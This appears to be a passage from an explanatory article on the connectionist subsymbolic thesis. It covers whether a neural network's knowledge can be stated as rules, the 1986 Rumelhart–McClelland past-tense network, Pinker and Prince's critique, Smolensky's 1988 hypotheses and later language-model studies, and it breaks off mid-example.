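# The connectionist subsymbolic thesis: can what a neural network knows be stated as rules?

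## What it means to say that a network's knowledge is not a set of rules

The connectionist subsymbolic thesis holds that what a trained artificial neural network knows lies in the numerical strengths of its connections, and that nobody can fully state this knowledge in the concepts and rules that people use to describe the task. Connectionism is the approach to psychology and artificial intelligence that models thinking with such networks, so the thesis is also, by extension, a claim about minds. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky named the thesis in *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988), and the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland defended a related view. Their opponents, the classicists, hold that thinking consists of manipulating structured symbols in ways that depend on their structure. Jerry Fodor, Zenon Pylyshyn, Steven Pinker and Alan Prince were the most prominent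 classicists in the late 1980s. The dispute has since spread to language models, which are much larger networks of the same general kind.

People have used the phrase "cannot be stated as rules" to make at least four different claims, and evidence against one is often not evidence against the others. Telling them apart requires some background on how rule-based programs and networks work.

### Rules and symbols

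A rule here is a general statement of what to do or conclude under a stated condition. The stock example is "To form the past tense, add *-ed*." On the classicist account, as McClelland and Patterson describe it, this rule takes any item identified as a verb stem and returns the stem with the ending attached. It applies in the same way regardless of the verb's meaning, sound or frequency.

Symbolic AI programs often store such rules as productions, which pair an "if" part with a "then" part. A production system keeps a list of productions alongside a working memory of current facts. It looks for a production whose "if" part matches the memory, carries out the "then" part, which usually changes the memory, and then looks again. One production might be "if the patient has a fever and a stiff neck, conclude that meningitis is possible", and a second might match that conclusion and request a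 test. The rules are stored separately, and a programmer can read them, delete one or add another.

Such a program manipulates symbols. *Subsymbolic Computation and the Chinese Room* (Chalmers, 1992) illustrates them with LISP, a programming language long favoured in AI. The LISP symbol ELEPHANT stands for elephants and is atomic, meaning that the program only ever handles it whole. Its label is arbitrary, so the program would run exactly as before if a programmer replaced ELEPHANT with an unused word throughout.

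Explicit rules are a good model of a person following instructions. A physics novice who works through a problem step by step, for example, applies rules that other people can read and check. Smolensky points out that classical cognitive science also assumed that an expert who simply sees the answer, or a native speaker who simply talks, unconsciously follows the same kind of rules, expressed in much the same concepts.

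By the 1980s, the researchers abandoning that assumption thought it had a poor record. AI systems built on it seemed too brittle to match real expertise. Getting experts to put their knowledge into rules looked impractical in many important domains, especially common sense. And researchers had learned almost nothing from the assumption about how the brain represents knowledge. Smolensky lists these complaints and adds that several leading connectionists had themselves spent years trying to make the rule-based approach work. Networks offered a way around the difficulty of getting rules from experts, since they learn from examples and nobody has to write the knowledge down first. That difficulty is also unsurprising if expertise does not consist of rules at all. None of this shows that the thesis is true, and Smolensky did not claim that it did. He called the motive for the connectionist alternative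 a hunch and thought a substantial test of it was at least a decade away.

### How a network computes

A network consists of simple computing elements, the units. Each unit carries a number, its activation, and each connection between two units carries a number of its own, its weight. A unit works out its activation from the units that feed into it:

a_j = f(Σ_i w_ij a_i)

Here a_i is the activation of unit i, w_ij is the weight on the connection from unit i to unit j, and the sum runs over all the units connected to j. When unit i is active, a positive weight raises the total for unit j and a negative weight lowers it. The function f turns this total into unit j's activation. In the simplest case, f is a step function that turns the unit on if the total reaches a threshold and leaves it off otherwise.

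In 1986 Rumelhart and McClelland, in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, used a softer version, in which a unit switches on with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(net − θ)/T))

where net is the weighted sum, θ is the unit's threshold and T is a "temperature" that sets how random the unit is. A unit whose sum exactly equals its threshold goes on half the time. As T shrinks towards zero, the curve approaches the plain step.

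To use a network, one sets the activations of its input units to encode the problem, lets activation pass along the connections, and reads the answer off the output units. Many networks also have hidden units between the input and output units. The answer a network gives for each input depends on the weights, so the weights do the job that the program does in an ordinary computer.

The network learns those weights from training examples. Rumelhart and McClelland's procedure compares the network's output for an example, unit by unit, with the correct output. If a unit is right, nothing changes. If a unit stayed off when it should have been on, the procedure raises the weight from every active input by a small fixed amount and lowers the unit's threshold by the same amount. If a unit went on when it should have stayed off, the procedure does the reverse. Suppose all the weights into a step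 unit start at 0, its threshold is 0.1, and two inputs are on. The weighted sum is 0, which is below the threshold, so the unit stays off. If it should have been on and the fixed amount is 0.1, the two weights rise to 0.1 each and the threshold drops to 0. The next time those two inputs are on, the sum is 0.2 and the unit fires.

Rumelhart and McClelland's network had no hidden units, so every weight led straight to an output with a known correct value. Hidden units are harder to train because the training examples don't specify what their values should be. Procedures such as backpropagation solve this by calculating how much each weight, including those leading into hidden units, contributed to the error at the output. Training therefore determines what the hidden units respond to, and the designer has to discover it afterwards.

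Understanding the thesis also requires the idea of a distributed representation, in which a concept is a pattern of activation over many units and each unit takes part in many such patterns. The networks that Smolensky had in mind represent concepts this way, though a designer could instead give every concept its own unit, one for *dog* and one for *elephant*. In the past-tense network, for instance, the verb *go* is a large pattern over fine-grained features of sound. A single feature may record something like a rounded sound with a front sound before it and a back sound after it, and people who use the word *go* do not think in those terms.

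Chalmers considers exchanging the patterns for *elephant* and *dog* inside a working network. Unlike a LISP program, the network would stop functioning properly, and adjusting the weights to repair the damage would interfere with its other representations, which use the same units and weights. Chalmers also notes that a network with one unit per concept is better classed as a symbolic system, despite its architecture. The thesis therefore applies only to distributed networks.

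### Are the weights not rules already?

A reader may object that a trained network is just a finite list of numbers plus an equation for using them. "If the weighted sum of these inputs reaches the threshold, switch on" is an if-then statement, and writing one for each unit gives a complete and exact set of rules for the whole network. Researchers do nearly this whenever they run a network on an ordinary digital computer.

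The objection is correct, and the more careful connectionists granted it. Chalmers says that connectionist systems follow rules, but he denies that the rules operate at the level where the system's states have meanings. Smolensky makes the same point about programs that simulate networks. The symbols in such a program stand for activation values and connection strengths, not for verbs, elephants or anything else the task is about. Since digital computers and networks can simulate each other, Smolensky regards the choice between the two machines as a non-issue.

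Chalmers argues that the same reasoning does not make LISP programs subsymbolic, even though the computer stores ELEPHANT as a string of bits and no single bit means anything. He says that the program always handles those bits as a whole and that any other string would have worked equally well, so the bits merely implement the symbol. By contrast, each unit in a distributed pattern separately affects what happens next, so treating the pattern as a single item would lose part of the explanation.

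If any exact description counts as a set of rules, every network has one, and the claim that its knowledge "cannot be stated as rules" is false. For the thesis to be a substantive claim about what can be stated, it has to restrict either the vocabulary of the rules or their length. It could be the claim that no exact rules can be stated in the concepts of the task, or that no rules are appreciably shorter than the network's weights.

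For example, a unit might have twenty inputs, each on or off, with every weight set to 1 and a threshold of 10. The statement "the unit fires when at least ten inputs are on" describes it completely.

Now try to write the same behaviour as a list of if-then rules whose conditions mention only single inputs: "if inputs 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 9, 12, 14, 17 and 20 are on, fire". The list needs one rule for each way of choosing ten inputs out of twenty, which is 20!/(10! × 10!), or 184,756 rules. No cleverer list will do. Consider an input pattern with exactly ten inputs on. Some rule must fire for it. If that rule required only nine of the ten, it would still fire after the tenth went off, when the unit should be silent. So the rule has to name all ten, and a different choice of ten needs a different rule. (Listing the cases in which the unit stays silent is slightly cheaper, at 167,960.)

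A connectionist can cite this example as a very simple unit whose behavior no reasonably short list of conditions can describe. A classicist can reply that the list was a poor choice of rule language, because a production system that can keep a running count would need only a few productions. Both are right, so the length of a description means little until we specify the vocabulary it uses.

A unit with twenty on-off inputs can receive only 1,048,576 different patterns, so an exact table of conditions exists for it, whatever its weights. If each input stands for an ordinary concept, the table is written in the concepts of the task. The claim about vocabulary therefore cannot sensibly be that a conceptual description is impossible in principle, and Smolensky himself writes of what is "tractable".

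### Four claims

Two of the claims concern the descriptions just discussed. The other two concern what is inside the network.

*No stored rules* is the claim that the network contains no rule that it looks up and follows. It comes from Rumelhart and McClelland, who were opposing the view that a speaker's brain holds the rules of grammar as explicit statements in a subsystem the speaker cannot consult. They used the example of a honeycomb, which they credited to Bates. A rule can describe the honeycomb's regular shape, but the shape arises from the forces that balls of wax exert on each other when pressed together, and the rule is not written anywhere in the wax. Rumelhart and McClelland did not deny that rules describe language well, only that a good description has to be part of the mechanism.

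McMillan and Smolensky (1988), in *Analyzing a connectionist model as a system of soft rules*, tested the distinction between describing and containing rules on the past-tense network. A traditional rule applies only when its condition is met, whereas a matrix of weights produces some output for any input. They trained a separate copy of the network on each of eleven classes of English verbs and taught each copy to give no output for verbs outside its class, which supplied something like the missing condition. Then they added the eleven matrices together. On a measure where 1 is a perfect match, the sum scored 0.87, against 0.95 for the network trained on all the verbs at once. They concluded that the network's knowledge can be viewed either as no rules at all or as eleven "soft rules". The evidence is a little weaker than that, because the weighted mixture of the eleven matrices that came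 closest to the original weights scored only 0.52. Eleven soft rules can do most of what the network does, but the experiment does not show that the trained weights are themselves divided into eleven.

Smolensky claims that no complete, formal and precise description of the network exists at what he calls the conceptual level, which uses the concepts people consciously apply to the task. In his view, such a description exists only at the subconceptual level, in terms of units, activations and weights.

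*No short description* is the claim that no account in any vocabulary is much shorter than the list of weights. The vision researcher David Marr (1977) gave an early statement of the idea in *Artificial Intelligence*, about computational problems in general. He observed that some problems have a clean theory of what is to be computed and why, separate from any algorithm, as the Fourier transform does. Others may be solvable only by many processes acting at once, "whose interaction is its own simplest description". His leading candidate was protein folding, and he suspected that the grammar of natural language might be another. Marr also noted that failing to find a clean theory does not show that none exists, which weakens any such claim.

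*No separate beliefs* is the claim that the network has no distinct parts or states that correspond to single propositions it knows. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) stated it most sharply in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, and the Churchlands argued in the same direction. In everyday psychology, a person can forget that the car keys are in the refrigerator and forget nothing else. Older models of memory allowed for this because they stored each belief as a sentence, a labelled node or a set of productions, any of which can be removed by itself. Ramsey and colleagues argued that certain networks have no such separate item to remove. They concluded that if human memory works like those networks, there are no beliefs as common sense conceives them, but they did not argue that human memory does work that way.

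None of the four entails another, and a few simple cases are enough to show it. Let the twenty inputs of the unit above be symptoms and its output a diagnosis. The unit looks up no rule. Nor does it have a separate part for each of the 184,756 sufficient combinations of symptoms; cutting a single connection disables 92,378 of them at once. Yet "at least ten of the twenty symptoms" is an exact description, it is short, and it uses the doctor's own concepts. (Someone could insist that the unit has just one belief, the general one. Then the claim about separate beliefs depends on which propositions one counts as known.)

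A telephone directory, by contrast, can't be reproduced from anything much shorter, but its entries are stored, separate, exact and in everyday terms. A program that simulates one of Smolensky's networks looks up a rule, the activation equation, but it has no exact conceptual description and no separate part for each thing the network knows. A network with one labelled node per proposition represents each belief separately without storing any rule, and the numerical influences among those nodes might still be impossible to state exactly in the concepts of the task. A network with no exact conceptual description could still follow a short equation, in quantities that the people who do the task have no words for.

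## 1986: a network that learned English past tenses without stored rules

Children learning English often get an irregular verb right, then wrong, then right again. A child who has been saying *went* starts to say *goed*, or even *wented*, and may take several years to return to *went* for good. Nobody around the child says *goed*, so imitation cannot explain the error. Children can also inflect verbs they have never heard. In 1958 the psychologist Jean Berko persuaded children to use the made-up verb *rick*, and they tended to say *ricked* for the past tense. Researchers took these two facts as strong evidence that children had unconsciously learned a rule, "add *-ed*", and were applying it too widely.

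David Rumelhart and James McClelland chose the past tense for their 1986 network because it was a common example in arguments for rules. They wanted to show that a network with no rule written into it could go through the same stages as a child learning English. Smolensky and others soon cited the result as a leading example of connectionism. Pinker and Prince replied with 121 pages of criticism in *On Language and Connectionism* (1988), and the past tense became the main test case for the claim that a speaker needs no stored rules.

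### Turning a verb into features

The network has 460 input units for the sounds of a verb's stem and 460 output units for the sounds of its past tense. Every input unit connects to every output unit, giving 211,600 weights, all of which start at zero.

A layer of units has no built-in order, so with one unit per speech sound, *pit* and *tip* would turn on the same three units. Rumelhart and McClelland therefore borrowed Wickelgren's 1969 scheme, which describes a word as a set of sounds in context. Each sound forms a triple with the sounds before and after it. *Came* has three sounds (k, A and m in their notation) and so three triples: #kA, kAm and Am#, where # marks the edge of the word. They called each triple a Wickelphone. The set usually determines the word, because the overlapping triples usually fit together in only one order.

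There are too many Wickelphones to use directly. English has about 35 speech sounds by their count, which gives 45,325 possible triples, and connecting every input triple to every output triple would take about two billion weights. The triples are also too specific. In an example Pinker and Prince adapted from the linguist Morris Halle, an English speaker who pronounces *Bach* in the German way knows that the past tense of a verb *to Bach* would end in a *t* sound, as *walked* does, although no English verb ends in the sound of *Bach*. The speaker is relying on the fact that the vocal cords do not vibrate during the final sound of either *Bach* or *walk*. A network with a separate unit for each triple cannot use this shared property.

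Rumelhart and McClelland solved both problems by breaking the sounds into features. They classified each sound on four dimensions, such as where in the mouth the speaker makes it and whether it is voiced. The four dimensions have ten values between them, and an eleventh value marks the edge of a word. A Wickelfeature combines one value of the middle sound with one value of each neighbour. For example, the triple kAm turns on the Wickelfeature "interrupted consonant, vowel, interrupted consonant", and so does the middle of *map*. Rumelhart and McClelland cut the 11 × 10 × 11 = 1,210 possible Wickelfeatures to 460, mainly by dropping those in which the two neighbours' values came from different dimensions. Each triple turns on 16 of the 460. They also deliberately blurred the code by making each word turn on most of the Wickelfeatures that differ from its own in one neighbour, so that what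 the network learns about one verb carries over to similar verbs.

The output is another pattern over Wickelfeatures, and it almost never spells a word exactly. A second, fixed network finds the string of sounds that best accounts for it. In most tests, Rumelhart and McClelland supplied the candidates. For *give*, these were *gave*, *give*, *gived* and *gaved*, and the network gave each a strength according to how much of the output it explained. They estimated that an unrestricted search over strings throughout training would have taken over three years of computer time, so they ran one only in the final test on new verbs. The well-known curve for *went* and *goed* therefore shows which of a few supplied answers best fitted the output.

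### Ten verbs, then 420

Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network on ten very common verbs. Eight were irregular, including *come*, *go* and *take*, and two were regular, *look* and *live*. After ten rounds, the network did well on all ten. They then added 410 verbs of medium frequency, 334 of them regular, and ran another 190 rounds on all 420.

Performance on the first eight irregular verbs dropped at once. From about round 11 to round 30, forms with *-ed* were stronger than the correct forms. After that the correct forms became stronger again, and by round 200 the network made almost no errors on the 420 verbs. Its accuracy on irregular verbs followed the U-shaped curve that psychologists had described in children.

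A miniature network from the same chapter, with eight input units and eight output units, makes it easier to see why new verbs would damage old ones. Each input pattern turns on one unit from 1 to 3, one from 4 to 6, and either 7 or 8. The correct output repeats the first two choices and swaps the last, so 2-4-7 becomes 2-4-8. Rumelhart and McClelland called this the rule of 78. It covers 18 patterns, but they made 1-4-7 an exception by requiring it to stay unchanged.

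They first trained the small network on the exception and one regular pattern, 20 times each, and each output unit came out right close to 90% of the time. With only two patterns, nothing marked either one as the exception. Then they trained it on all 18. In every round, eight patterns with input 7 on required output 8 to be on, and only the exception required it to be off. After ten rounds the network was regularising the exception, 1-4-7, and after 40 it still got outputs 7 and 8 wrong for that pattern more than half the time. By round 500 the same 64 weights produced both the regular patterns and the exception. The weights from inputs 1 and 4 had become strongly positive to output 7 and strongly negative to output 8, which overrode the regular swap when both inputs were on. Other weights had shifted so that similar patterns, such as 1-5-7, still came out regular.

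The full network also matched children in some details. Its early errors were mostly like *goed*, and errors like *wented* grew relatively stronger later, as Kuczaj found in a study of children. It also tended to leave verbs that already end in *t* or *d* unchanged, as preschoolers do. Pinker and Prince granted that Rumelhart and McClelland had not designed the model with these details in mind.

For the last test, Rumelhart and McClelland froze the weights and presented 86 rarer verbs that were not in the network's training. The network got over 90% of the output features right, and almost 85% even for the 14 irregular verbs. Guessing would get half the features right, so these figures are less impressive than they sound. The free choice among strings, which counted any string with a strength of at least 0.2 as a response, is more informative. For 60 of the 72 regular verbs, the correct past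 tense reached that threshold, and for 48 it was the only string that did. The network produced both *wept* and *weeped* for *weep*, and both *clung* and *clinged* for *cling*.

Rumelhart and McClelland took these results as support for the view they had illustrated with the honeycomb. On their account, a child does not have to discover the rules, or even that there are any, and never has to decide whether a verb is regular. The same procedure handles *walk*, *go* and *rick*. They considered describing the whole network as one large rule or as a store of memorised pairs, but found neither description quite right. The pairs are stored in the weights, but similar pairs blend and reinforce one another, so no particular set of weights belongs to *go* and *went*.

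### Pinker and Prince's objections

Pinker and Prince called the model a tour de force and praised the precision of its predictions. They then examined it as a theory of what English speakers know, starting with the encoding. In Oykangand, an Australian language, *albal* means "straight" and *albalbal* means "ramrod straight". Both words consist of the triples #al, alb, lba, bal and al#, so the model encodes them identically. *Slit* and *silt* have no triples in common, although speakers find them similar enough that words have often changed from one pattern to the other, as when English *hross* became *horse*. The encoding also makes unnatural patterns easy. No known language forms the past tense by reversing the stem, so that *brag* becomes *garb*, but the network could do this as easily as leaving the word unchanged, by connecting each Wickelfeature to its mirror image.

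These are faults in the input code, which a connectionist could replace. But the designers had built a good deal of knowledge about language into the code by hand, particularly through the blurring. Pinker and Prince pointed out that the blurring partly restores the single speech sound as a unit, which the triples had hidden. The people who chose the features therefore deserve part of the credit for the network's generalisations.

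Rumelhart and McClelland reported that the network produced the correct past tense for 60 of the 72 new regular verbs in the test, but Pinker and Prince counted 24 failures among the same verbs. The difference comes from 12 verbs for which the network gave both a right and a wrong form, such as *mailed* and *membled* for *mail*, or *toured* and *toureder* for *tour*. For another 12 verbs, failures on both counts, it never produced the right form. Six of these, *jump*, *pump*, *soak*, *warm*, *trail* and *glare*, got no response above the threshold. Several others got a double ending, such as *typeded* for *type*.

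Rumelhart and McClelland had argued that such lapses were no worse than children's, since Berko's kindergarten and first-grade children gave the regular form for only 51% of her invented verbs. Pinker and Prince answered that such experiments underestimate what children know, and that children grow into adults who have no trouble producing the past tense of *soak*. They traced the network's lapses to its lack of variables. The rule "add *-ed* to the stem" contains a variable, *stem*, and works the same way whatever sounds the stem has. The network has only links between particular sound features, and nothing that stands for a stem in general, so it can fail to produce a clear answer for a verb with the wrong mix of features. It also could not learn in full generality to repeat a word, a common way of forming words in the world's languages, because it has no operation for copying any given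 stem.

Other objections concern information that the network never receives. Its input contains only sounds, so it cannot distinguish verbs that sound identical but have different past tenses, such as *ring* (*rang*) and *wring* (*wrung*), or *lie* meaning "tell an untruth" (*lied*) and *lie* meaning "recline" (*lay*). These objections are decisive against the 1986 network, but they would not apply to a network whose input also identified the word.

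Pinker and Prince found a subtler case in verbs that come from nouns. A hockey player who hits an opponent with a high stick has *high-sticked* him, and nobody says *high-stuck*. Soldiers *ringed* a city with artillery, not *rang* it. A baseball batter whose fly ball was caught *flied out*. Pinker and Prince's explanation is that irregularity is a property of verb roots, and a noun has no past tense that could be irregular. When speakers turn a noun into a verb, the new verb takes the regular ending, even if it sounds like an irregular one. Speakers follow this principle without being taught it, and sometimes despite being taught otherwise. When people began to say *joy-rided* in the 1920s, guardians of correct usage tried and failed to make them say *joy-rode*.

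The linguist George Lakoff had suggested that meaning could explain the same facts, with a verb's central sense taking the irregular form and its extended senses taking the regular one. Pinker and Prince replied that verbs such as *come*, *take* and *set* have dozens of extended senses and keep their irregular forms in all of them. Their examples suggest that the past tense depends on how a word is built, which is a matter of grammatical structure, not sound. A network could receive that information too, but it would then be using the distinctions that Rumelhart and McClelland had hoped to do without.

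They also objected to treating the past tense in isolation. The regular ending has three pronunciations, as in *walked*, *jogged* and *patted*, and the network learned all three. The same choice appears in participles and in adjectives made from nouns, such as *hooked*, *horned* and *one-handed*. The *-s* ending follows a parallel pattern in plurals, possessives and several other places. A linguist states this pattern once, as a fact about which sounds English allows next to each other. Separate networks for each ending would each have to learn the pattern, and it would be an accident that they all learned the same one.

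### The jump in vocabulary

The U-shaped curve was the network's most celebrated result, and Pinker and Prince traced it to the training schedule. The share of regular verbs rose from 20% in the first ten rounds to 80% from round 11 on, and performance began to drop exactly when Rumelhart and McClelland made that change. With a different schedule, the same network could have produced a curve of almost any shape.

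Rumelhart and McClelland knew that parents do not suddenly start using hundreds of regular verbs. They supposed that a child learns the past tense only of verbs whose present tense is already familiar, and that the child's vocabulary grows explosively at some point. Pinker and Prince checked this against records of four children's speech. Regular verbs made up about half of each child's verbs throughout, with no rise before the errors began, and the errors did not always follow a burst in vocabulary. While one of the children, Eve, was making the errors, the adults talking to her used irregular verbs three times as often as regular ones, counting every use of a verb.

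Pinker and Prince also argued from plurals. Most English nouns are regular, including the common ones, so children don't start with a vocabulary of mostly irregular nouns that regular ones later outnumber. Yet they still go through the same sequence. One boy, Adam, said *feet* nine times in the recordings before he first said *foots*. Pinker and Prince thought the most likely cause was that children take time to recognise *go* and *went* as forms of the same verb, and can't start looking for a pattern until they do.

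They also showed that a system of rules can make the same errors. They sketched a program that proposes a rule for each verb it is given and merges rules that make the same change. A rule's strength is the number of verbs that have fitted it so far. When several rules apply, the program uses the one with the highest score, which is the rule's strength times the proportion of the verb's features that its condition matches. Suppose an irregular rule with strength 1 matches 75% of a verb's features and the regular rule matches 20%. The irregular rule scores 0.75. The regular rule scores 0.4 when its strength is 2 and 0.8 when its strength reaches 4, at which point the program adds *-ed* to a verb it previously got right.

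Pinker and Prince did not offer this program as a serious theory of how children learn the past tense, but it weakens the original argument considerably. Competition between patterns and sensitivity to how many verbs follow each one are enough to produce *goed* after *went*, and a system can have both with or without rules. We therefore cannot tell from the sequence of errors whether a child or a machine contains a rule.

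### One system or two

Pinker and Prince thought that rules described regular past tenses and networks described irregular ones. Irregular verbs come in loose families, such as *sting*, *string* and *swing* or *blow*, *grow* and *throw*. Resemblance to a family makes an irregular form easier to remember, but it doesn't guarantee that a verb is irregular, since *flow* and *glow* are regular. Regular verbs have no such families, and *walked* is no better an example of a regular past tense than *genuflected*. Pinker and Prince proposed that speakers memorise irregular forms and generate regular ones by rule, and that a form in memory blocks the rule. On their account, a child who says *goed* has learned the rule, but the memory of *went* does not yet reliably block it.

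Pinker later developed this into an account he called words and rules. In this account, memory is associative, so similar words support one another much as they do in a network, and the rule applies whenever memory supplies no form. Experiments with invented verbs supported the division. People readily accepted *splung* as the past tense of *spling*, which sounds like *sting* and *string*, but they did not accept *nust* for *nist*. They added *-ed* just as reliably to the odd-sounding *ploamph* as to the ordinary-sounding *plip*. Given the same verbs, the 1986 network depended strongly on similarity for both regular and irregular forms.

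Connectionists answered mostly by building other networks. Some added a hidden layer and trained their networks on artificial vocabularies, so they could vary how many words followed each pattern and how often each word appeared. A symbolic learning program outperformed the existing networks on unseen verbs by a wide margin, and a redesigned network then outperformed the program. In 2002, McClelland and Patterson were still defending a single-system connectionist account.

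Pinker and Prince mainly wanted to know which theory is true of people, and better networks did not answer that question. In a letter replying to the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, they denied ever having claimed that networks of this type could not, in principle, learn the past tense. In a shorter letter, Prince and Pinker (1988) argued that connectionists had to choose between defending a specific kind of network, which makes testable predictions and may be wrong, and defending networks in general, which can compute practically anything. If they chose the second, the explanation would have to come from the rules that a particular network happened to carry out.

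The choice is fair if "networks in general" means every possible arrangement of units and weights. But researchers can take a middle course by specifying an architecture, a training procedure and a set of examples, then seeing what the network learns. They can then test the result without having decided in advance whether it contains anything like a rule. Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) looked back on the debate after 25 years and found it unclear who had won. They thought its lasting effect was to turn language research away from abstract descriptions of what speakers know and towards the statistics of the language speakers hear.

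### Newer networks, and what their behaviour can show

Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, revisited the past-tense task with the networks then used in language engineering. An encoder-decoder network takes in the stem one symbol at a time and then produces the past tense one symbol at a time, so it needs no Wickelfeatures and receives *albal* and *albalbal* as different inputs. They reported that such networks avoid most of Pinker and Prince's criticisms without simplifying the task. The networks still need further information to distinguish homophones such as *ring* and *wring*.

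A network that produces correct past tenses may also still not inflect verbs the way people do. Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater (2019) looked more closely at how the same type of network inflected invented verbs. Its agreement with human judgements varied from one training run to the next, and even the combined results of many runs matched those judgements less well than an older rule-based model did.

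Later work has moved from the past tense to other kinds of word formation, and from small networks to large language models, which learn by predicting the next piece of text. Hofmann and colleagues, in *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024), studied how such a model turns adjectives into nouns, which English does inconsistently (*available* becomes *availability*, but *selfish* becomes *selfishness*). The researchers fitted two kinds of cognitive model, one that learns rules and one that works by analogy with known words, to the language model's training text, so that all three had the same evidence about English. They then compared each cognitive model's predictions with the language model's choices, and concluded that analogy plays a bigger part in how language models generalise than researchers had thought.

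This is a better test than checking whether a network gets its words right, because it compares a rule-based explanation directly with a rival. It is also relevant to whether a network contains stored rules, though it can't settle the question. Nobody disputed that the 1986 network had none. Its designers had left no place for a rule, and Pinker and Prince agreed that no unit or weight in it corresponds to the regular rule, a word or an exception. But they disputed whether a speaker's mind is built the same way, and the network's failures on *soak* and *glare* are evidence that it isn't.

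If a network has hidden layers, its design no longer guarantees that it has no rule. Training might produce a part that copies any stem and adds an ending, which would act as a rule even though no programmer wrote it. A network without such a part might also add *-ed* to *ploamph* if it has seen enough varied verbs, because every sound in *ploamph* has appeared in some regular verb before. The two networks could give identical answers on every verb an experimenter tried. Hofmann and colleagues also compare choices, so they show which kind of model best predicts a language model's behaviour. Finding out whether the language model has a part that acts as a rule requires examining its activations and weights.

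## 1988: Smolensky's subsymbolic hypothesis

The past-tense network modeled one small task. Two years later, Smolensky set out what a whole class of networks would imply about the mind if they turned out to be good models of it. His main question was how an exact account of such a network relates to an account in familiar concepts, such as *verb* or *past tense*. He answered that the familiar account would often be a good approximation but rarely exact. He started from the different ways people know things.

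### Instructions and intuition

Physics textbooks, national laws and an organisation's rules all put knowledge into sentences. Smolensky says this works so well because many people have access to the sentences, different people can check whether a conclusion follows from them, and a beginner can apply them with very little experience of the subject. To use this knowledge, a person recalls or reads an instruction, carries it out and goes on to the next. Smolensky calls the part of the mind that does this the conscious rule interpreter. He regards an ordinary serial computer as a machine that does the same thing faster and without mistakes, which explains why rule-based programs are good models of novices.

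An expert's knowledge has none of these three advantages. A physicist who sees the answer to a problem by intuition cannot pass on whatever produced it, may get a similar problem wrong tomorrow, and needed years of practice to reach that level. Smolensky calls the source of such behaviour the intuitive processor. He holds it responsible for perception, practised movement, fluent speech, intuition in games and problem solving, and presumably all animal behaviour.

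Smolensky rejects the classical assumption that experts follow rules unconsciously, which he calls the unconscious rule interpretation hypothesis. It is Hypothesis 4 in his article, and he divides it into a claim about form and a claim about meaning. Under Hypothesis 4a, the intuitive processor runs rules written in a language-like code and carries them out in sequence. Under Hypothesis 4b, the symbols in those rules stand for essentially the same concepts that people use when they think about the task consciously.

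Smolensky expected networks to be able to follow rules once they could process language. A network that had memorised "if this condition holds, do that" would store the sentence as a pattern of activation. When a situation activated the part of the pattern for the condition, the connections would restore the rest, and the network would carry out the action. In a plain sense, it would be looking up and following a stored rule. With practice, other connections would gradually come to link the situation directly to the response, until the network responded before it could recall the rule. Smolensky's view was therefore that skilled performance does not depend on stored rules, though a network can have some. He admitted that hardly any existing network could interpret rules in this way.

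### Hypothesis 8

Smolensky proposed hypothesis 8 in place of hypothesis 4. It has three parts, and the first, 8a, replaces the claim about form. The state of the intuitive processor at any moment is a list of numbers, one for each unit, and a differential equation governs how the numbers change. The weights are the constants in this equation and constitute the processor's knowledge. If the network learns, a second differential equation governs how the weights change.

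Hypothesis 8b replaces the claim about meaning with the claim that the intuitive processor uses distributed representations. The simplest alternative is to let each unit stand for an everyday concept and each weight for the strength of an association. Smolensky thought such a network might explain how quickly people name a word in different contexts, but could not handle answering questions or judging grammar. Symbols in a symbolic program can have simple meanings because the programmer can make the operations on them as complicated as necessary. A unit can do little more than add up its inputs and pass the total through a function, so the complexity has to be in the meanings instead.

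The equations of a network built like this describe how units affect each other without referring to concepts. The effect of one concept's pattern on another's therefore has to be worked out, usually only approximately. This is why Smolensky claims that a complete, formal and precise description is available only at the subconceptual level. In hypothesis 8c he states the claim cautiously, in terms of what is "generally tractable". He words it more strongly when he sums up all three parts as hypothesis 8, writing that the intuitive processor "does not admit" such a description at the conceptual level. The summary goes further than 8c because a description that nobody can work out in practice may still exist.

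The words "complete", "formal" and "precise" also limit the claim. An incomplete description can be exact about some aspects of the processing and leave out the rest. An informal one can describe complicated behaviour in qualitative terms. An imprecise one can hold up to some margin of error, or under an idealisation such as unlimited time. Smolensky expected to find useful conceptual descriptions of all three kinds. So a rule that correctly predicts 98% of a network's answers is not evidence against his hypothesis, nor is an exact account of one small component.

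A symbolic program that accounted exactly and completely for a network's behaviour, with the network serving only as hardware, would be evidence against Smolensky's hypothesis. He wrote that this would be "a genuine defeat" for the research programme. In a commentary published with the article, the philosopher Robert Van Gulick complained that Smolensky never defines "complete" or "precise". He also doubted that an exact formal description of the brain's intuitive processing exists at any level.

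### The comparison with physics

The levels of an ordinary computer are related differently. A compiler turns a chess program into machine instructions, which the circuits carry out. Someone who knows the program can predict every move without knowing anything about the circuits, because the program describes the play exactly.

Smolensky compared symbolic models to classical mechanics and subsymbolic models to quantum mechanics. Classical mechanics predicts the path of a billiard ball very accurately, although the ball consists of particles that do not obey classical laws. Quantum mechanics can explain why classical laws work for billiard balls but fail for electrons. Smolensky wanted subsymbolic theory to do the same for symbolic models, by identifying when a symbolic description holds and explaining why it does.

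On this view, an exact prediction also requires describing the system in different terms. A physicist explains the temperature of a gas by describing its molecules, which do not individually have temperatures. Similarly, an exact explanation of why a speaker says *went* would describe units that do not stand for words.

Smolensky places the subconceptual level between the conceptual and neural levels, and he lists several ways in which the networks of the time differed from the cerebral cortex. For instance, their units have no location in space, and they exchange continuous values, whereas distant neurons exchange discrete signals. Even an exact account of a network may therefore be only a rough approximation of a person.

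In 1988, Smolensky's comparison with physics was an ambition with few results to support it. Physicists can calculate how large the error in classical mechanics will be for an object of a given size, but Smolensky had no general method for calculating the error in a conceptual description of a network. He had only a handful of examples that suggested where the errors come from.

### Coffee in a cup

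A conceptual description of a network needs something in the network to count as each concept. At a meeting of the Cognitive Science Society in 1984, Zenon Pylyshyn suggested a way to find the representation of coffee: take the pattern for a cup with coffee and subtract the pattern for a cup without coffee. Smolensky tried this on an imaginary set of units. In his example, a cup with coffee activates units for:

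- an upright container with a handle
- a hot liquid
- a burnt odour
- a brown liquid with a flat top surface
- a brown liquid with curved sides and bottom
- a brown liquid touching porcelain

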